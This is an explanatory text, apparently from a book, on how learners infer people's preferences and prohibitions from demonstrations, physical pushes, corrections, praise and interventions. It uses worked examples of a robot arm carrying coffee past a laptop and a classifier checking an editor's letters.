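A learner that minimises the total length of its explanation has no reason to separate her wishes from her lapses. Any explanation that predicts her behaviour contains a description of that behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest such description. "She does this, and it's exactly what she wants" adds almost nothing to that minimum. The explanation that she is careless on Fridays has to describe her wishes and her lapses separately, so it can hardly be much shorter and may well be longer.

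There are two ways to resolve this, and both use something besides the behaviour. The learner can make stronger assumptions, for example that people are more often careless than perverse, or that the editor's standards are the same every day. Or it can use other evidence about her. Someone could ask her on Monday about the letters she passed on Friday, or the company could give her a pile of test letters and pay her for every unsupported date she finds. Her aim in that exercise would be fairly clear, so the dates she missed would show how she makes mistakes, provided she makes the same kind in her ordinary work. Skalse and Abate mention that Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the model of choice and the reward in separate steps and ran into considerable practical difficulties.

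### Inferring prohibitions from what people avoid

So far, everything the user dislikes has been a penalty that a large enough benefit could outweigh. But he may not allow the cup over his laptop at all, however long the detour. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to infer such prohibitions from demonstrations. It usually takes the reward as known and looks for actions that would have given the demonstrator a high reward but that he never took.

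According to Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, these methods assume that the demonstrator maximises expected reward while keeping expected cost at or below a limit. If the limit is the lowest possible cost, usually zero, the prohibition is absolute. A higher limit allows some breaches as long as the average cost stays within it.

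For small problems with absolute prohibitions, the survey gives a method by Scobee and Sastry. It looks for a set of forbidden states and actions that solves this problem:

maximise log P(paths that the set rules out) − α × size of the set

subject to: the set rules out no demonstrated path

Here P is the probability of the paths under noisily rational choice with no prohibitions, and α controls how strongly the learner prefers a short list of prohibitions. The learner therefore forbids whatever a person with this reward would very likely have done but nobody in the demonstrations did.

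Liu and colleagues give an example with a short route worth 10 points and a longer one worth 9. Suppose the short route crosses the laptop, there is also a looping route worth 4, and the user takes the 9-point route five times in a row. Without any prohibition and with β = 1, he would choose that route with probability 0.27 each time, and all five times with probability about 0.0014. If crossing the laptop is forbidden, the probability of all five choices rises to 0.97. Forbidding the looping route as well would raise it to 1, but this adds so little to the objective that any α above 0.0025 leaves that route allowed. The method therefore has a sensible way to distinguish a route the user avoids because it is useless from one that is forbidden.

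A penalty would explain these demonstrations too. If crossing the laptop loses 2 points, the short route is worth 8 and the user prefers the 9-point detour. The two explanations predict different behavior only on another table, where the detour is worth, say, 7. There, a robot that has learned the penalty will cross the laptop, but one that has learned the prohibition will not. Liu and colleagues use a comparison like this to argue that prohibitions and penalties carry over differently to new situations. The comparison does not show that the prohibition is right, because the penalty describes the user better if he would rather risk his laptop than wait longer for his coffee.

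Several prohibitions can also explain the same path. The learner can choose between them by preferring a short list, but someone more worried about safety may prefer the opposite policy. Liu and colleagues describe a method by Lindner and colleagues that treats all unfamiliar behaviour as unsafe. It allows only policies whose average features match those of the demonstrations or some mixture of them. Its great advantage is that the learner does not need to know the reward. But if the only feature is the distance between cup and laptop, and the demonstrators kept average distances of 25 and 40 centimetres, the robot is not allowed to keep the cup 60 centimetres away on average. Subramanian and colleagues offer a compromise in which the designer chooses a level of confidence, and the method aims to return a prohibition that is at least as strict as the true one with that confidence. It can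 also indicate when the designer has collected enough demonstrations.

In larger problems, the learner cannot list every possible set of prohibitions, so it works in rounds. It finds the best policy under the prohibitions inferred so far, compares the result with the demonstrations, and adjusts the prohibitions. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) follows this pattern. It finds a policy that earns as much of the known reward as possible without violating the inferred prohibitions more than the demonstrator does, and it trains a classifier to separate the states that policy visits from those the demonstrator visits.

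Many of these methods require the learner to try out actions, and it may break the rule it is trying to learn. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) avoid this by learning only from safe demonstrations. They first use the demonstrations to train a model of how the robot moves. Without a robot having to perform them, the model then generates small variations on each demonstration that would have earned more reward. Because the demonstrator did not choose these variations, the learner treats them as violations of the rule.

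The method also uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions from optimisation. If a small change would have brought more reward and the demonstrator did not make it, a constraint must have stopped him, and he must have been right at its limit. A constraint has no effect on him when he is well inside its limit. If the user guides the cup past the laptop at a distance of 20 centimetres when 19 would have been shorter, that is evidence for a limit of 20. A reward that only puts a weight on distance cannot express this limit, because it always favours being farther away. A reward function could include the limit, for example as a heavy penalty below 20 centimetres, but someone would first have to know where to put it. A method that finds the limit is therefore useful to anyone who wants an error criterion. In simulated control tasks, Zhang and colleagues report more accurate constraints and safer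 behaviour than with earlier methods that learn from fixed data, even though the data for those methods may include breaches.

Tests in this field usually hide a simple rule and check whether the learner finds it. In the benchmarks that Liu and colleagues survey, a simulated walking robot may not move left of −3 on a horizontal axis or exceed a speed of 1 unit. The more realistic tests use recordings of traffic on German motorways, with a maximum speed of 40 metres per second (144 kilometres an hour) or a minimum distance of 20 metres between cars. These rules clearly define what is restricted and the limit, but include almost no conditions on when they apply. A safe distance depends on speed, traffic and weather, and Liu and colleagues list constraints that change with circumstances as an open problem. They also find that methods that learn from fixed datasets are unstable and sensitive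 to their settings, and that researchers have rarely tested learned constraints outside simulation. Success on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a method could recover a particular person's rules.

All of these inferences except Lindner's need a known reward, because without it nobody can tell whether an avoided action would have been rewarded. If the reward is unknown too, the ambiguity grows. The user who likes his coffee to take a long route avoids the laptop even without a prohibition. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) uses differences between demonstrators to infer constraints. The method sorts demonstrations into groups, learns separate reward weights for each group, and infers the constraints that all groups share. If patient and impatient members of a household all keep their cups away from the laptop, a common rule becomes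 more plausible, though they may just share a dislike.

The editor's letters are even harder to learn from. No one has a formula for how much a sentence is worth to a customer, so a learner can't easily tell which of the sentences she left out would have been valuable. Liu and colleagues suggest inferring constraints for language models directly from examples of acceptable text, but present this as a question for future research.

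Even when the reward is known perfectly, the method can mistake an option the user never noticed for one he forbids. Suppose there is a fourth route, behind the monitor, worth 12 points, and the user has never noticed it. If he had considered it and were free to take it, the probability of five trips by the 9-point route would be about one in four million, even with the laptop route forbidden. The learner therefore has much stronger evidence that the route behind the monitor is forbidden than it ever had for the laptop route. The more points an unnoticed route is worth, the higher the probability the learner assigns to the user forbidding it. This is an error about the person's set of options, and Skalse and Abate report that Freedman and colleagues (2020) found such errors catastrophic in some cases. More demonstrations from the same user would raise that probability further. The learner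 would do better to start moving the arm slowly along the new route and see whether he stops it.

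## Reading a physical correction as evidence of what a person wants

When the user pushes the arm away from his laptop, he improves a path the robot has already planned. He doesn't have to perform the whole task, as he would in a demonstration, or know the best route. The evidence is the difference between the path the arm was following and the one he seems to want instead.

A push lasts only a moment, so the learner has to estimate the corrected path. Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, do this by bending the robot's original path. Moving only the point where the user pushed would put a sudden jump in the path, so their method spreads the change smoothly over the neighbouring points and keeps both ends fixed.

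### What else the person could have done

Jeon and colleagues, who treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, also give the learner a grounding function. This maps each option to the robot behaviour it stands for, because a reward function scores behaviour and a shout of "stop" is not robot behaviour. The noisily rational formula then becomes

P(option) ∝ exp(β × reward of the behaviour the option stands for)

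If an option could stand for several behaviours, the formula uses their average reward. Applied to the coffee arm, the scheme looks like this:

| What the user does | His options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Guides the arm through the task | Every possible path | The path itself |
| Picks the better of two paths | The two paths | The path itself |
| Pushes the arm | Every possible push | The planned path, bent by that push |
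| Switches the arm off | Switching it off or leaving it on | Staying put, or finishing the planned path |
| Gives an instruction | Every instruction he might give | All the paths that obey the instruction |
| Praises or scolds the arm | Praising or scolding | The path the arm took (praise), or the path he expected (scolding) |

A learner that considers what other instructions the user could have given can rule out silly readings of the one he gave. For example, an arm that never leaves the cabinet perfectly obeys "don't go over the laptop", but if the user had wanted it to stay in the cabinet, he would probably have said so.

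What the learner can find out about a user's limit from a push depends on which pushes were possible. Suppose the user pushes the cup 20 centimetres away from the laptop. One kind of user gets 1 point for every 20 centimetres of distance. Another gets 1 point once the cup is at least 20 centimetres away and nothing more for going farther. If the only options are to leave the arm alone or push it 20 centimetres, and β is 1, both users push with probability 0.73. If a push of 40 centimetres is also possible, the first user stops at 20 with probability 0.24 and the second with probability 0.42. Stopping at 20 is then evidence that 20 is enough, by a factor of about 1.7. The factor shrinks if pushing takes effort, since the first user may have stopped because he got tired.

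The learner also can't learn from a push where the cup should end up, because every bent path ends where the original did. Jeon and colleagues point out that demonstrations, by contrast, do carry information about the goal.

When a person gives several kinds of feedback, the learner can multiply their probabilities, as long as each piece depends only on the reward. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were the most informative while the learner knew little, and comparisons became more useful later. Combining kinds of feedback is harder on a real robot arm. According to *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), earlier methods needed either prior information about the person's task or reinforcement learning to find the best path, and both are awkward when someone is standing next to the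 robot.

The kind of feedback a person chooses may be informative too. A user who hits the off switch could have nudged the arm instead, so he presumably thought a nudge was not enough. This is one of the few ways a physical signal can indicate how serious an error is.

### From a push to new weights

To learn from a push exactly, the arm would have to compare the bent path with every other path the user might have asked for, while it is still moving. Bajcsy and colleagues use an approximation that leaves only two paths to compare, the original and the bent one. They then look for weights that make the bent path better by as much as possible without straying far from the old weights:

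maximise (reward of corrected path − reward of original path) − (distance between new and old weights)² ÷ 2α

The solution is to change each weight by α times the change in its feature. In the derivation, the step size α is also the variance of the learner's prior belief about each weight, so a large step suits a learner that started out unsure of its weights.

With penalties instead of rewards the sign flips. Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the rule in this form:

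new penalty = old penalty − α × (feature on corrected path − feature on original path)

Suppose the arm measures the length of the path, the tilt of the cup and how close the cup comes to the laptop. It starts with a penalty of 1 each for length and tilt, and no penalty for closeness to the laptop. The user pushes the arm aside, and α is 0.1.

| | Closeness to laptop | Length | Tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
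| Original path | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Corrected path | 1 | 12 | 3 |
| Change | −4 | +2 | +1 |
| Old penalty | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| New penalty | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The arm has learned to avoid the laptop, as the user wanted, but it now also penalizes long paths and tilted cups less. If he still minds both as much as before, these two changes are mistakes. His push made the path longer because the arm had to go around the laptop, and it tilted the cup because it is hard to push a robot arm precisely. If he made the same correction ten times, the tilt penalty would reach zero and the arm would no longer avoid tilting the cup, even if that spilled his coffee.

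One push is also not enough to change which path the arm chooses. Under the old penalties, the original path's total was 12 and the corrected path's was 15. Under the new ones, the totals are 11.8 and 12.7, so the arm still chooses the original path over the laptop. A second identical push would bring the penalties to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8, and the totals to 11.6 and 10.4. In practice the arm replans after each push, so the second push would start from a somewhat different path.

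The arm changes its weights as well as its path, so it can apply a correction elsewhere. If there is a second laptop farther along the table, the arm will keep away from that one too.

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the rule on a real robot arm with seven joints. Their ten participants all had technical backgrounds. In three tasks, the arm tilted the cup, carried it too high above the table or took it over a laptop. Each participant did every task twice with an arm that learned from pushes, and twice with one that gave way and then returned to its planned path. With the learning arm, participants used significantly less force and spent less time pushing, and the arm performed the tasks better. On a seven-point scale, their average rating of how well the arm understood them was 5.1 for the learning arm and 1.7 for the other. However, they did not find the learning arm easier to predict, and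 one participant said that after a hard push "sometimes it would seem to fall into another mode."

This is good evidence that people can convey a goal to a robot by pushing it, but much weaker evidence that the robot can discover a person's own preferences. Bajcsy and colleagues had no access to those preferences, so they chose the goal and showed participants the desired path beforehand. Each task also had only one unknown weight, so the arm had little opportunity to learn the wrong thing from a push.

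### When the person knows that the robot is learning

So far, the user has pushed the arm exactly as far as he wanted it to go, but if he knows how the arm learns, he has a reason to exaggerate. In the worked example, a push that changed every feature by twice as much would have had the effect of two pushes. He might therefore push the cup 40 centimetres away from the laptop when 20 would be enough, and a learner that assumes he pushed it exactly as far as he wanted will infer that he wants 40.

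An assistance game describes this situation as a game between the person and the robot, who receive the same reward, although only the person knows what it is. The person chooses actions partly for what they will teach the robot, and the robot interprets them with that in mind. The robot can also act to learn, for example by slowing down near the laptop to give the person time to object. A solution to the game gives the best policy for both players. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described this game in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and Losey and colleagues regard it as the most general account of physical correction.

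Nobody can solve the game quickly enough to control a moving arm. Even the simpler problem of learning hidden weights from a person whose way of pushing is fixed takes too long to solve exactly, so Losey and colleagues let the robot plan as though it will know the true weights at the next moment. A robot that plans this way never acts to learn more about the weights. Under this simplification, the quick update did only slightly worse than a calculation that kept a probability for each candidate weight. In a simulation with one unknown weight, their normalised regrets (the shortfall from the ideal path) were 0.62 and 0.55 respectively.

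*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) also drops the game-theoretic model and assumes that a person who corrects a robot does not think about how the robot will respond. That is probably reasonable for a first push, but less so once the user has noticed that the arm under-reacts.

### Which changes the person intended

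Losey and colleagues have the learner update only the penalty for the feature that changed most, which is a blunt way to avoid the mistaken lessons about length and tilt. In the worked example, closeness to the laptop changed by 4, length by 2 and tilt by 1, so the new penalties are 0.4 for closeness, 1 for length and 1 for tilt.

The rule simplifies a more careful method. For each feature, the learner would predict how the best path would change if only that feature's weight changed, then pick the feature whose predicted effect best matches the push. Raising the laptop penalty would also make the path longer, so the learner would predict some extra length and not treat it as separate evidence of what the person wants. These predictions take too long to compute during a push, so Losey and colleagues assume that each weight mainly affects its own feature.

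Which feature changed most also depends on the units. If someone measured length in units a tenth of the size, its change would be 20, and the rule would pick length instead of the laptop. Losey and colleagues avoid this by scaling all features to be equally sensitive, so the designer has to choose the right scales before the user touches the arm.

In simulations, a clumsy user who wanted the cup closer to the table also tended to pull it toward himself. He had to correct the robot arm on an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight, but 3.56 when it updated only one. The two update rules performed identically for a user who made no mistakes.

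The results with twelve real participants were more mixed. In one task, the arm's only fault was carrying the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. When both faults needed correcting, the one-feature rule learned weights significantly closer to the right ones. When only the height was wrong, it was better than the rule that updated everything at leaving the angle alone, but worse at learning the height. In both tasks, the one-feature rule moved weights in the wrong direction less often, and participants reported less need to undo what the arm had learned. But they did not push with significantly less force or for significantly less time.

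The researchers had told participants which rule the arm was using. Some may have adapted their pushes to suit the rule, for instance by correcting one thing at a time, so a user who doesn't know the rule might benefit less.

A learner that updates only one feature after each push adopts a single explanation of that push. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) describes a learner that also tracks the uncertainty in its estimate of what the user wants. In the paper's example, the arm is carrying a cup of coffee, and the user pushes it away from a laptop that is near a table. The push also moves the cup away from the table, so a learner that keeps only its best guess will avoid both, although the user might not mind the arm carrying coffee over the table. The paper's learner has high confidence that the user wants the cup kept away from the laptop,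 but low confidence about the table.

It uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. The filter replaces the fixed step size with one that depends on the learner's uncertainty. In the simplest case, with one weight that never changes and a feature that rises in step with it,

step = uncertainty ÷ (uncertainty + noise in the correction)

If both quantities start at 1, the first correction moves the estimate halfway toward the value it suggests. The uncertainty then falls to 0.5, so the second correction moves the estimate only a third of the way. With several weights, the filter also records how errors in one estimate correlate with errors in another.

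While the user is still giving corrections, the learner can use this record to choose a starting position, or the position of a laptop in a virtual scene, where it expects the next correction to reduce its uncertainty most. It can calculate this before he pushes, because the expected drop in uncertainty in a Kalman filter does not depend on what he then does. Once he has stopped giving corrections, the learner can use the record to act cautiously and keep the arm away from the table.

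The filter assumes that the user means to show the arm his ideal path and misses it only by random error. People often do less than that. A user may push the arm just far enough to save his keyboard and then go back to his email. A weaker assumption is that his push made the path better. In the worked example, this means that the corrected path costs less than the original:

4 × laptop penalty > 2 × length penalty + 1 × tilt penalty

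If the penalties for length and tilt are both 1, the laptop penalty must be above 0.75. Both updates stopped at 0.4, so neither satisfied this inequality. A cutting-plane method enforces it at once by discarding every set of weights that violates it and choosing a new estimate from those that remain. Each further push adds another inequality. Jin and colleagues use cutting planes to learn from directional corrections, which indicate which way the motion should change but not by how much.

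The inequality stays the same if all three changes are halved or doubled, so it no longer matters whether the user exaggerates. But the learner can no longer use his stopping at 20 centimetres as evidence about his limit. If it treats the inequality as certain, one shove in the wrong direction can permanently rule out his true weights.

Some pushes are improvements only in combination with others. To get the cup around a tall vase, the user might first lift the arm, which by itself only makes the path longer, and then move it sideways. A learner that interprets the lift separately may conclude that he wants the cup carried high. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) criticises earlier methods for ignoring such connections between corrections, and proposes learning from the whole sequence instead.

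### When no known feature explains the push

None of these methods can learn about a feature that the designer left out. If the user pushes the cup away from his own body, an arm whose only features are the laptop, length and tilt will treat the push as a correction to one of those instead.

Bobu and colleagues have the robot infer β, the reliability of the person's choices, along with the weights. The inferred β is high if some set of weights makes the person's behaviour look sensible, and low if the behaviour looks random under every set. A low β suggests that something is missing from the robot's list of features. The weights must have a fixed overall size for this to work, because doubling the weights has the same effect as doubling β.

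One example is a robot arm that moves a cup and represents only efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. After a perfect simulated demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, the arm assigned most of the probability to the right weights and the highest β. When a real person demonstrated the same thing less neatly, it found the right weights with a lower β. But after a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body, which none of its features measured, it spread the probability almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β.

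A moving arm needs a faster test. It calculates the smallest push that would have changed its known features as much as the actual push did, and compares the two:

β ∝ 1 ÷ (size of actual push² − size of smallest sufficient push²)

Suppose the user pushes with a strength of 5. If a push of 4.9 would have had the same effect on the known features, those features account for nearly all of his effort. If a push of 1 would have been enough, most of his effort went into something the arm can't measure. β is then about 24 times lower than in the first case, and the arm changes its weights only a little. Bobu and colleagues also suggest that the arm could ignore the push or, when working with someone, stop and ask what they meant.

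A low β can mean either that the arm lacks a feature or that the user is clumsy, and Lourenço and colleagues leave telling the two apart to future work. I worry more about the opposite mistake, where β is high but the feature is wrong. If the user pushes the arm to protect a stack of papers beside the laptop, the laptop feature will explain his push very well, and the arm will wrongly infer, with high confidence, that he cares about the laptop. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the wrong features can explain input well, especially when the robot has many to choose from. Only more varied corrections, such as a push when the papers are somewhere else, would expose the error.

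A robot may also have the right feature but fail to recognise where it applies. Lourenço and colleagues consider an arm that has learned to avoid a laptop in one position before the laptop is moved to another. When the arm cannot explain a push, it shifts the original and corrected paths, in calculation only, to the laptop's old position and checks whether a known feature would explain the push there. In a simulated example, the laptop feature was zero on both paths at the new position. At the old position, it fell from 20.13 on the original path to 18.6 on the corrected one, while a vase feature stayed at zero. The arm therefore moved its laptop feature to the laptop's new position. If no known feature had explained the push, the arm would have asked the user to teach it a new one.

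Feature traces are one way to teach a robot a feature it lacks. In Feature Expansive Reward Learning, the user guides the robot's arm from a place where the feature is strong to a place where it is weak, for example from directly above a laptop to well away from it. A neural network then learns a feature whose value falls along each trace, with similar values at all the starting points and similar values at all the end points. Unlike a push, a trace is explicitly a demonstration of one property and the direction in which it decreases. The robot still has to learn how much that property matters.

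Traces made with the arm can be ambiguous too. If a cup stands next to the laptop, moving the arm away from one also moves it away from the other. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) suggest moving the laptop instead. Their method, FERRET, replays the same robot motion while the person rearranges the scene until the motion is acceptable. Because the arm's path, speed and posture stay the same, none of them can explain why the motion became acceptable.

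One version of FERRET describes each object by its type, its position relative to the robot's gripper, and properties such as whether it is open, fragile or hot. Moving the laptop to the left then changes its relative position in the same way as moving the gripper to the right, so the system can learn from either. Two other versions use a network that infers the relations between objects.

Ngui and colleagues compared these models with Feature Expansive Reward Learning in three scenarios. In the first, the arm had to avoid a laptop. All the models learned this from traces made by moving the arm, but only the version with relative positions learned much the same feature from traces made by moving the laptop. In the second, a harmless cup stood beside the laptop, and no model could tell from the arm's movements which object mattered. When the traces were made by moving the laptop away from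 the cup, the relative-position version learned a feature close to the right one, while the two network versions marked too wide an area as forbidden.

In the third scenario, the user's rule was that the arm had to avoid the laptop only when it was carrying an open cup. The traces moved the arm, and an equal number of "no preference" traces showed that its position did not matter when the cup was closed. Feature Expansive Reward Learning has no information about whether a cup is open, so it learned the same feature for open and closed cups. The two network versions had almost no error for the closed cup, but the designers had put "open" on the list of properties in advance. The method could not have represented a rule that depended on whose laptop it was.

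Moving an object also doesn't isolate what the user cares about as completely as Ngui and colleagues claim. A laptop that moves away from the arm's path may also move closer to the edge of the table or farther from the cup, and the user may care about either. They suggest that the user could stop moving the object at the boundary of what is acceptable, which could reveal the user's limit, but they leave the use of such edits to future work. They also made all the traces themselves and ran no user study, so nobody knows yet whether a person who sees hot coffee approaching their laptop would move it or grab the arm.

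## Training a model by correcting it in a loop

A user who has pushed a robot arm away from his laptop can watch its next trip and push again if the cup still comes too close. Interactive machine learning builds training around this second look. The same steps repeat until the person is satisfied or gives up:

1. The model labels something or acts.
2. The person reviews the result and corrects it.
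3. The model updates.
4. The person sees the effect and chooses what to correct next.

In the course slides *Interactive Machine Learning*, Knox restricts the term to cases where people give this input deliberately, as teachers. Celemin and colleagues also include recommender systems, whose users may not be trying to teach anything. The editor falls in between, because she corrects drafts mainly so she can send them.

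### Correcting a label and correcting a reason

*Interactive machine learning* (Fails and Olsen, 2003) introduced an early example, Crayons, a tool for building camera-based interfaces by painting on pictures. In an example that Knox reproduces, a designer who wants the computer to find skin paints a few strokes on a hand and a few on the background. Crayons then trains a classifier and shows how it labels the rest of the picture. The first classifier labels too much of the hand as background, so the designer paints over the missed skin. The second labels some background as skin, and the designer corrects this by painting again. Training has to be fast because the designer waits for each new classifier, whereas training in classical machine learning can take days.

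Designers typically paint around 100,000 of the roughly 1.5 million pixels in twenty pictures, because they paint only the ones they need to correct. The training data therefore consists largely of mistakes that a designer noticed. Crayons uses these corrections to draw a boundary between skin and background, based on a handful of the more than 150 features it measures for each pixel, without the designer having to explain what makes a pixel skin.

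A classifier's boundary can be right about every example so far and still follow the wrong rule. Suppose a classifier checks letters before the editor sees them. It measures whether a draft mentions a price, and whether it states a price that the company's list doesn't support. It passes a draft offering new sofa legs for £40, which isn't on the list, and the editor changes the label to "error". She also confirms that a draft with no price is fine.

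The classifier adds up its weights for the features that are present, and should output 1 for an error and 0 for an acceptable draft. The two labels require only that the weights sum to 1. A training method that favors small weights will make them equal.

| Draft | Rule: "mentions a price" | Rule: "states an unsupported price" | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented price | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Price from the list | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
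| No price | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In active learning, the system chooses which example a person labels next, usually the one whose label it predicts with the least confidence. Here that is the draft with a price from the list, because the two rules label it differently. If the editor says it is fine, the weight on mentioning a price drops to zero. But the system can only choose from the drafts it has, so if every price in them is invented, no label will separate the two rules.

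Explanatory methods let the person correct the reason as well. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020) describe the basic loop in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*. The system picks an example, predicts its label and shows which features it relied on, and the person can correct both the label and the features. For the sofa legs, the system would predict "error" and show the editor that it relied equally on the two features, and she would cross out "mentions a price".

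The system can turn this into training data by copying the draft, switching off the feature she crossed out and keeping the label. The copy describes an impossible letter, which states an unsupported price without mentioning a price, but the system can still fit the weights to it. The second weight must now be 1 on its own, so the first must be 0. The editor can therefore separate the rules without a letter that quotes the price list.

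*Interactive Machine Learning*, a review by Wondimu, Visser and Buche (2022), describes two systems of this kind. CAIPI, by Teso and Kersting, uses a separate tool called LIME to estimate which features mattered to each prediction. In Možina's argument-based method, an expert responds to cases that the model gets badly wrong with an argument, meaning a label and the reasons for it. For example, an editor might write that the draft is wrong because it gives a price that isn't on the list.

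This is the only kind of correction in the loop that gives the learner a reason, but the reason has to fit the available features, so someone must already have built the check against the price list. The editor's real rule covers every unsupported claim, not just unsupported prices, and crossing out "mentions a price" doesn't reveal that. If the system had a feature for each, the sofa-legs draft would have both, and she would need to explain again. Popordanoska and colleagues also acknowledge that such explanations can be unfaithful to the model, so the features shown may not be the ones the classifier used.

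Popordanoska and colleagues are more concerned about mistakes the system makes with confidence. The price classifier gives a score of 0 to a letter promising that the fabric will never fade, so nothing prompts it to query the editor about that letter. Its queries are about prices, where it improves and gives a sensible explanation each time, and the editor may come to believe that it works on everything. They call this narrative bias.

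They demonstrated it on artificial data, with 100 red points in 25 small clusters scattered among 941 blue ones. Labelling the points the classifier was least certain about kept the search around the red clusters already found, and left many of the others unexplored. Their alternative is to summarise the whole classifier, for example as a short list of rules, and let the person choose the next example. An editor who read "drafts without an unsupported price are fine" might well think of the fabric. However, the experiment replaced the person with a simulated teacher, which looked up the classifier's mistakes and supplied one of them. A real teacher would have to find the mistakes by reading the summary.

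A corrected label also doesn't show how serious an error is. ManiMatrix, a system by Kapoor and colleagues (2010) and one of Knox's examples, lets the user adjust a table of the classifier's mistakes to change how heavily it weighs each kind. The editor could use such a table to accept more false alarms about sound letters so that fewer invented prices get through.

### Praise and blame

Each action a model takes affects which situation it faces next. The simplest way to teach it is to score it as it acts, with a positive number for praise and a negative one for blame.

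TAMER, which Knox and Peter Stone developed, learns to predict the score a person would give to each action in each situation, then takes the action with the highest prediction. This works best if the same action always earns about the same score. COACH, from *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), assumes that the score depends on what the learner usually does. People praise an action that improves on the learner's recent behaviour and blame one that falls short of it. The model of this is the advantage function:

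advantage = value of this action − average value of what the current policy would do

Suppose the arm can carry the cup over the laptop, past its edge or well clear of it, and the user values these paths at 4, 7 and 10. Early in training, the arm goes over the laptop in eight of every ten tries and takes each of the other paths once, for an average value of 4.9. Later, it stays well clear in nine of every ten tries and passes the edge once, for an average of 9.7.

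| Path | Value | Score early in training | Score later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the laptop | 4 | −0.9 | −5.7 |
| Past the edge | 7 | +2.1 | −2.7 |
| Well clear | 10 | +5.1 | +0.3 |

The user praises the path past the edge at first and later scolds the arm for it, although his wishes haven't changed. A learner that expected fixed scores would find this very confusing. COACH copes because it uses each score only to make the action it has just seen more or less likely:

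change in the policy ∝ score × (direction that makes the action more probable)

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a version of COACH converges if the scores equal the advantage exactly, but real scores are cruder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), trainers could only give −1, 0 or +1, so the score shows which way to change the policy but not how far. Trainers also took time to react, and by the time a user says "no", the cup may be past the laptop. The original COACH allowed 0.2 seconds for this, while the later system allowed just over a second. If the allowance is wrong, the system applies the score to the wrong action.

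The learner gains a policy from this feedback. A scolding means the arm did worse than usual, and the user may praise behaviour he would never accept from a finished product. If he thinks any path within 20 centimetres of the laptop is an error, his early praise for the arm going past the edge hides that.

People also use praise for purposes that neither method accounts for. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The participants could send her a score between −1 and 1 at any moment, and could click on an object to attach the score to it. The instructions described the scores as feedback, and the learning algorithm treated them as a judgment of what Sophie had just done.

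Many participants used the scores they attached to objects to tell her what to do next. For eight participants, less than half of these scores concerned the last object she had used. The clearest sign was that 15 of the 18 praised an empty bowl or tray on the shelf in front of her, even though an empty container was not an achievement. Several said afterwards that they had tried to point out the next object but that it "didn't seem to work".

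On average, 69.8% of the scores were positive, and most participants gave more praise than criticism even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still mostly making mistakes. Some thought she would learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that criticism seemed to have no effect, since the algorithm did not visibly react to it. So much praise fits the advantage model rather badly. If people scored every action by its advantage, the scores would average zero under a fixed policy, so frequent praise would have to be balanced by less frequent but harsher blame.

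Seventeen of the 18 people still succeeded in teaching Sophie to bake, so a learner can misread much of what people mean and still learn a good policy. Working out people's standards from the same scores would be much harder, because it would require separating judgments from hints and encouragement.

### Learning from the model's own mistakes

Instead of scoring an action, a person can show what they would have done. Recorded demonstrations also show what a person would do, but a competent demonstrator rarely gets into trouble, so the recordings rarely show how to recover from it.

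Suppose a robot arm trained on demonstrations has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making its first mistake at each step. After that mistake, every step is wrong, because the arm is in a position the demonstrations didn't cover. Over 100 steps it takes an average of 4.9 wrong steps, and over 200 steps it takes 18.8, nearly four times as many. If the arm had the same chance of a mistake at every step but always recovered at the next, it would average only 0.1 and 0.2. Language models have a similar problem when they write letters. Once a model has invented a delivery date, its next sentence may ask the customer to stay at home that morning.

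DAgger, a method by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), collects corrections in the situations that the learner itself reaches. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, summarise how it works:

1. Run the current policy and record every state it visits.
2. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those states.
3. Add the answers to all the data from earlier rounds.
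4. Train a new policy on the combined data, and start again.

If the arm drifts over the laptop in the first round, the second policy is trained on what the user would do from there, so one mistake no longer leads to many more. Keeping the old data stops the policy from forgetting how to behave when nothing has gone wrong. According to Spencer and colleagues, the number of demonstrations ordinary imitation needs can grow with the square of the task's length, while the number of labels DAgger needs grows only in proportion to the length.

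The work falls on the expert, who has to label every state, including many that a competent robot would never enter. Labelling is also awkward because the expert's answers don't steer the robot. Without feeling the effect of those answers, the expert tends to respond late and then overcorrect.

DAgger trains a policy and cannot represent an action as different but acceptable. If the arm passes the laptop at 30 centimetres and the user would have chosen 35, his label differs from the arm's action, just as it would if the cup were directly over the keyboard.

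### Taking over when it is no longer good enough

The user takes control of the arm only when he can no longer tolerate its behavior, so the moment he chooses is evidence of where his threshold for acceptable behavior lies. The pushes in the previous section were evidence about reward weights, but with interventions the timing matters as well as the movement.

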